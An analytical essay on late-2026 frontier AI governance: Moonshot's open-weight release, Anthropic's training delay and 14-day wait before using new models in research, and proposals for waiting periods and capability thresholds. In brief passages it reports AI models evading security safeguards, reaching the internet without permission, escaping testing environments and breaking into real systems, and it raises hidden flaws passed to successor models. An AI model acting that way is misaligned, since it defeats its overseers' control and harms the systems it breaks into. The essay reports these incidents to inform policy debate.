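Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company had published the weights of earlier Kimi models, so this continued its usual practice. It did take one unusual precaution, which was to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data in order to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up

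(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 per cent

of the improvement, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

Moonshot can't recall the released copies of its model, but a student who uploads a small language model trained for a course can't recall copies of that model either. An irreversible release matters to the extent that it gives people something they couldn't otherwise have had, and it matters until they would have got it anyway.

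One can put a rough limit on the second quantity for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, people who wanted a downloadable model would have had to use one at most three months older. That is a short time for most purposes, but the calculation uses general benchmark scores, and the gap in hacking ability alone could be much wider.

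The decision affects people who had no part in it, including anyone who defends a computer network. Businesses and researchers also gained a strong model that they can run privately and that no supplier can withdraw.

The decision can provisionally be classed as fundamental. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a high hacking score, was ahead of other downloadable models and could not be recalled once released. Together, these facts justified a full study before 4 November, whatever happens next. If another developer publishes an equally capable model early in 2027 and nobody has traced a serious attack to Kimi K3.1 Pro by then, Moonshot will mostly have brought forward something that was about to happen anyway. The classification would be confirmed if someone used a modified copy for an attack that was not possible with older downloadable models.

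### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic was due to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the run until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as explaining that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time".

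Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model evaded security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

A delay is among the easiest decisions to reverse. Anthropic could start the run at any time and would lose only the time already spent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic will make that judgment itself, although it has given outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, access to its models similar to an employee's.

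The delay mainly hurts Anthropic, its customers and the shareholders it gained by going public earlier that month. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitors could use the time to catch up.

### Two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model, which forecasts when AI will reach various levels of ability under different policies. The simulated results vary widely, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

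The most important assumption is that Anthropic postpones the large run but continues the rest of its research. A run that begins in January can use what the researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than one begun six weeks earlier. On this estimate, faster progress later would cancel all but two to three days of the 42-day delay, leaving 5 to 7 per cent of it.

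Amodei is less sure of that. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), a footnote in the announcement says that continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two claims may not conflict, because Amodei was writing about Anthropic's schedule, whereas the forecast concerns the arrival of dangerous abilities, which may depend on several later models. A late start on one model can matter a good deal to the company that trains it even if it has almost no effect two models later.

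Anthropic gave security as a main reason for the delay, so the decision matters more than its nearly trivial effect on dates would suggest. A model's weights can't be stolen until it has been trained, and a theft would be as irreversible as Moonshot's publication. Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 technical staff from improving models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replaced some outside software with its own, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. How much those fixes helped depends on how serious the problems were, but even a handful of serious ones would be worth fixing before training a more valuable model.

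Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy such decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, so other companies may overestimate how much it matters. His more basic objection is that Anthropic pulls its competitors into a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as well as any race to be responsible.

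The delay is therefore incremental on present evidence. It would become fundamental if Anthropic made its "higher standard" a requirement for every later training run, or if competitors adopted a similar one. If training started in January with no explanation of what had improved, that would be evidence that neither is likely.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This looks smaller than its other commitment but may matter more. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen it.

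The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei points out that this covers a wide range of activity. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and nobody finds that alarming. At the other end, a model could build its successor, which builds the next, without any human understanding what is happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

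He proposed that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable frontier model could help improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The company's staff could still use their existing models, so research would continue.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these waits would delay superintelligence. Lifland used the same model to estimate the delays to two earlier stages. The table gives the median delays.

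| Length of wait | AI as good as the best human AI researchers (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The results are similar, but their agreement is weak support because they come from the same underlying model. They do explain why a two-week wait could matter more than a six-week delay, since the wait holds back the newest model in every round of research and the delay happens only once. Yet even the 60-day wait gains only about four months, because the researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had argued in September for the value of "an extra year or two", far more than his proposal would gain.

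Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would go much further. The AI Futures Project wants companies to stop AI research and development while governments negotiate an international agreement, since it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic can drop the wait at any time, but it can't take back what a new model has already contributed to the next one. For now, the wait is best classified as an incremental decision that prepares for a fundamental one. If Congress requires a wait of 60 days or more, the law will be the fundamental decision, and Anthropic will have supplied some early experience of how such a wait works. If Congress does nothing, the wait may become a fundamental decision for Anthropic alone, provided that Anthropic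 keeps it the first time a competitor is ahead. Keeping it under that pressure would be a much better test than applying it to a model that nobody urgently wants to use.

### How much stronger?

Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide which models qualify. The answer depends partly on which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model qualifies if it scores 20 per cent higher on an agreed index, and that a company's successive models score 100, 110 and 121. The third model scores 21 per cent higher than the first, but if the company compares each model only with the one before it and the gains stay at 10 per cent, the law would never delay a model. The agency whose budget grows by 10 per cent a year presents the same problem.

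*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes avoiding this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. The model that scores 121 would have to wait because it is 21 per cent stronger than the one that scores 100. A developer that wrongly classifies its model as exempt would pay a penalty. The proposal doesn't settle how large the penalty should be, or how much stronger a model must be to count as "substantially more capable".

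Agreeing on the index is also hard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, so developers can forecast it about as accurately as the loss.

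Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies, doesn't translate into particular dangers, and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat, for example with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable but would give ordinary text a very low probability, so its high perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a limit on perplexity could be useful alongside other rules.

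A waiting period requires less foresight than a limit on training because it starts after the model is trained, so nobody has to predict how strong the model will be. The developer can apply the wait to every new frontier model by default, test the model during that time, and end the wait early if the improvement proves small. Anthropic handled uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 in the same way.

Delaying a model that turns out to be a minor upgrade also loses little progress. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 10 per cent faster than they do with the old one. If they wait 60 days for it, they lose only 6 days' worth of progress at the old pace. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait would lose them 60 days' worth. Because the loss is small for minor upgrades, a company could apply the wait to every model without first deciding which are much stronger. The AI Futures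 Project has discussed a rule of this kind, which would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research.

A rule that covered every model would need exceptions. Under annawang's proposal, for instance, an outside auditor could let a developer use a new model early to deal with an emergency, such as an older model that was already causing harm. But exceptions for emergencies are easier to police than an exemption for small improvements. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. If the law covered only models that a developer admitted were much stronger, the delays would be shorter than those in the table.

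### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The accusation is that a powerful company is shaping its industry's rules to suit itself. Amodei's plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. Anthropic already does much of this, and a large company can afford it more easily than a new competitor.

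The objection is weaker against the waiting period. The company with the strongest model has the most to lose from not using it, and a small developer well behind the frontier would have no model to hold back. But the definition of "much stronger" could still favour established companies. If it meant stronger than any model already in use, a challenger that overtook Anthropic would have to hold back its new model while Anthropic kept using its old ones. Comparing each new model with the same company's last one would remove that advantage, but it would also make a company hold back a model even if competitors had surpassed it long ago.

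In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised nearly the opposite worry about Amodei's September essay, that AI companies might be left to regulate themselves. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Someone who accepts both objections might conclude that a public agency should set the length of the wait and decide which models it covers, without simply adopting the companies' definition. Amodei does want a federal agency to have such powers. One company adopted a 14-day wait even though its chief executive recommends at least 60 days, which is a good reason not to let developers set the number.

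### Use before release

OpenAI and Anthropic now treat internal use of a model as a separate decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. Anthropic recently limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions but first describes a delay in training as a delay in release. These decisions are easy to confuse because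 they all limit or delay access to a new model, but they protect against different things.

Internal use may matter more than release if AI speeds up AI research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as a threshold. A company can get this benefit from a model it never sells. Its staff may also give the model access to the company's code and computers, which no customer has, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't prevent all harm. In the summer of 2026, several companies' models escaped from internal testing environments, and some broke into real systems.

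There is also a good case that public release is the more fundamental decision. Millions of people can misuse a public model, while a company can watch a few thousand employees fairly closely. ChatGPT changed the industry because so many people used it, not because of anything it did for OpenAI's researchers. A company can also stop using a model internally in an afternoon.

That last point is only partly true, because switching off a model doesn't remove its influence from a successor if it wrote some of the successor's code or training data. Any error or hidden flaw it introduced may still be there, and researchers would have to find it. The first use of a much stronger model to build the next one is therefore a better candidate for the fundamental class than most public releases, especially those that add little to what customers already have.

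The decision is also easy to miss, because internal use often has no clear start. The most practical part of annawang's proposal addresses this. Before using a new model for anything except safety testing, a developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of its exact weights and wait a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but it lets the auditor check later which version the company used and when. Because someone at the company would have to file the fingerprint, the decision to start using the model would have a date.
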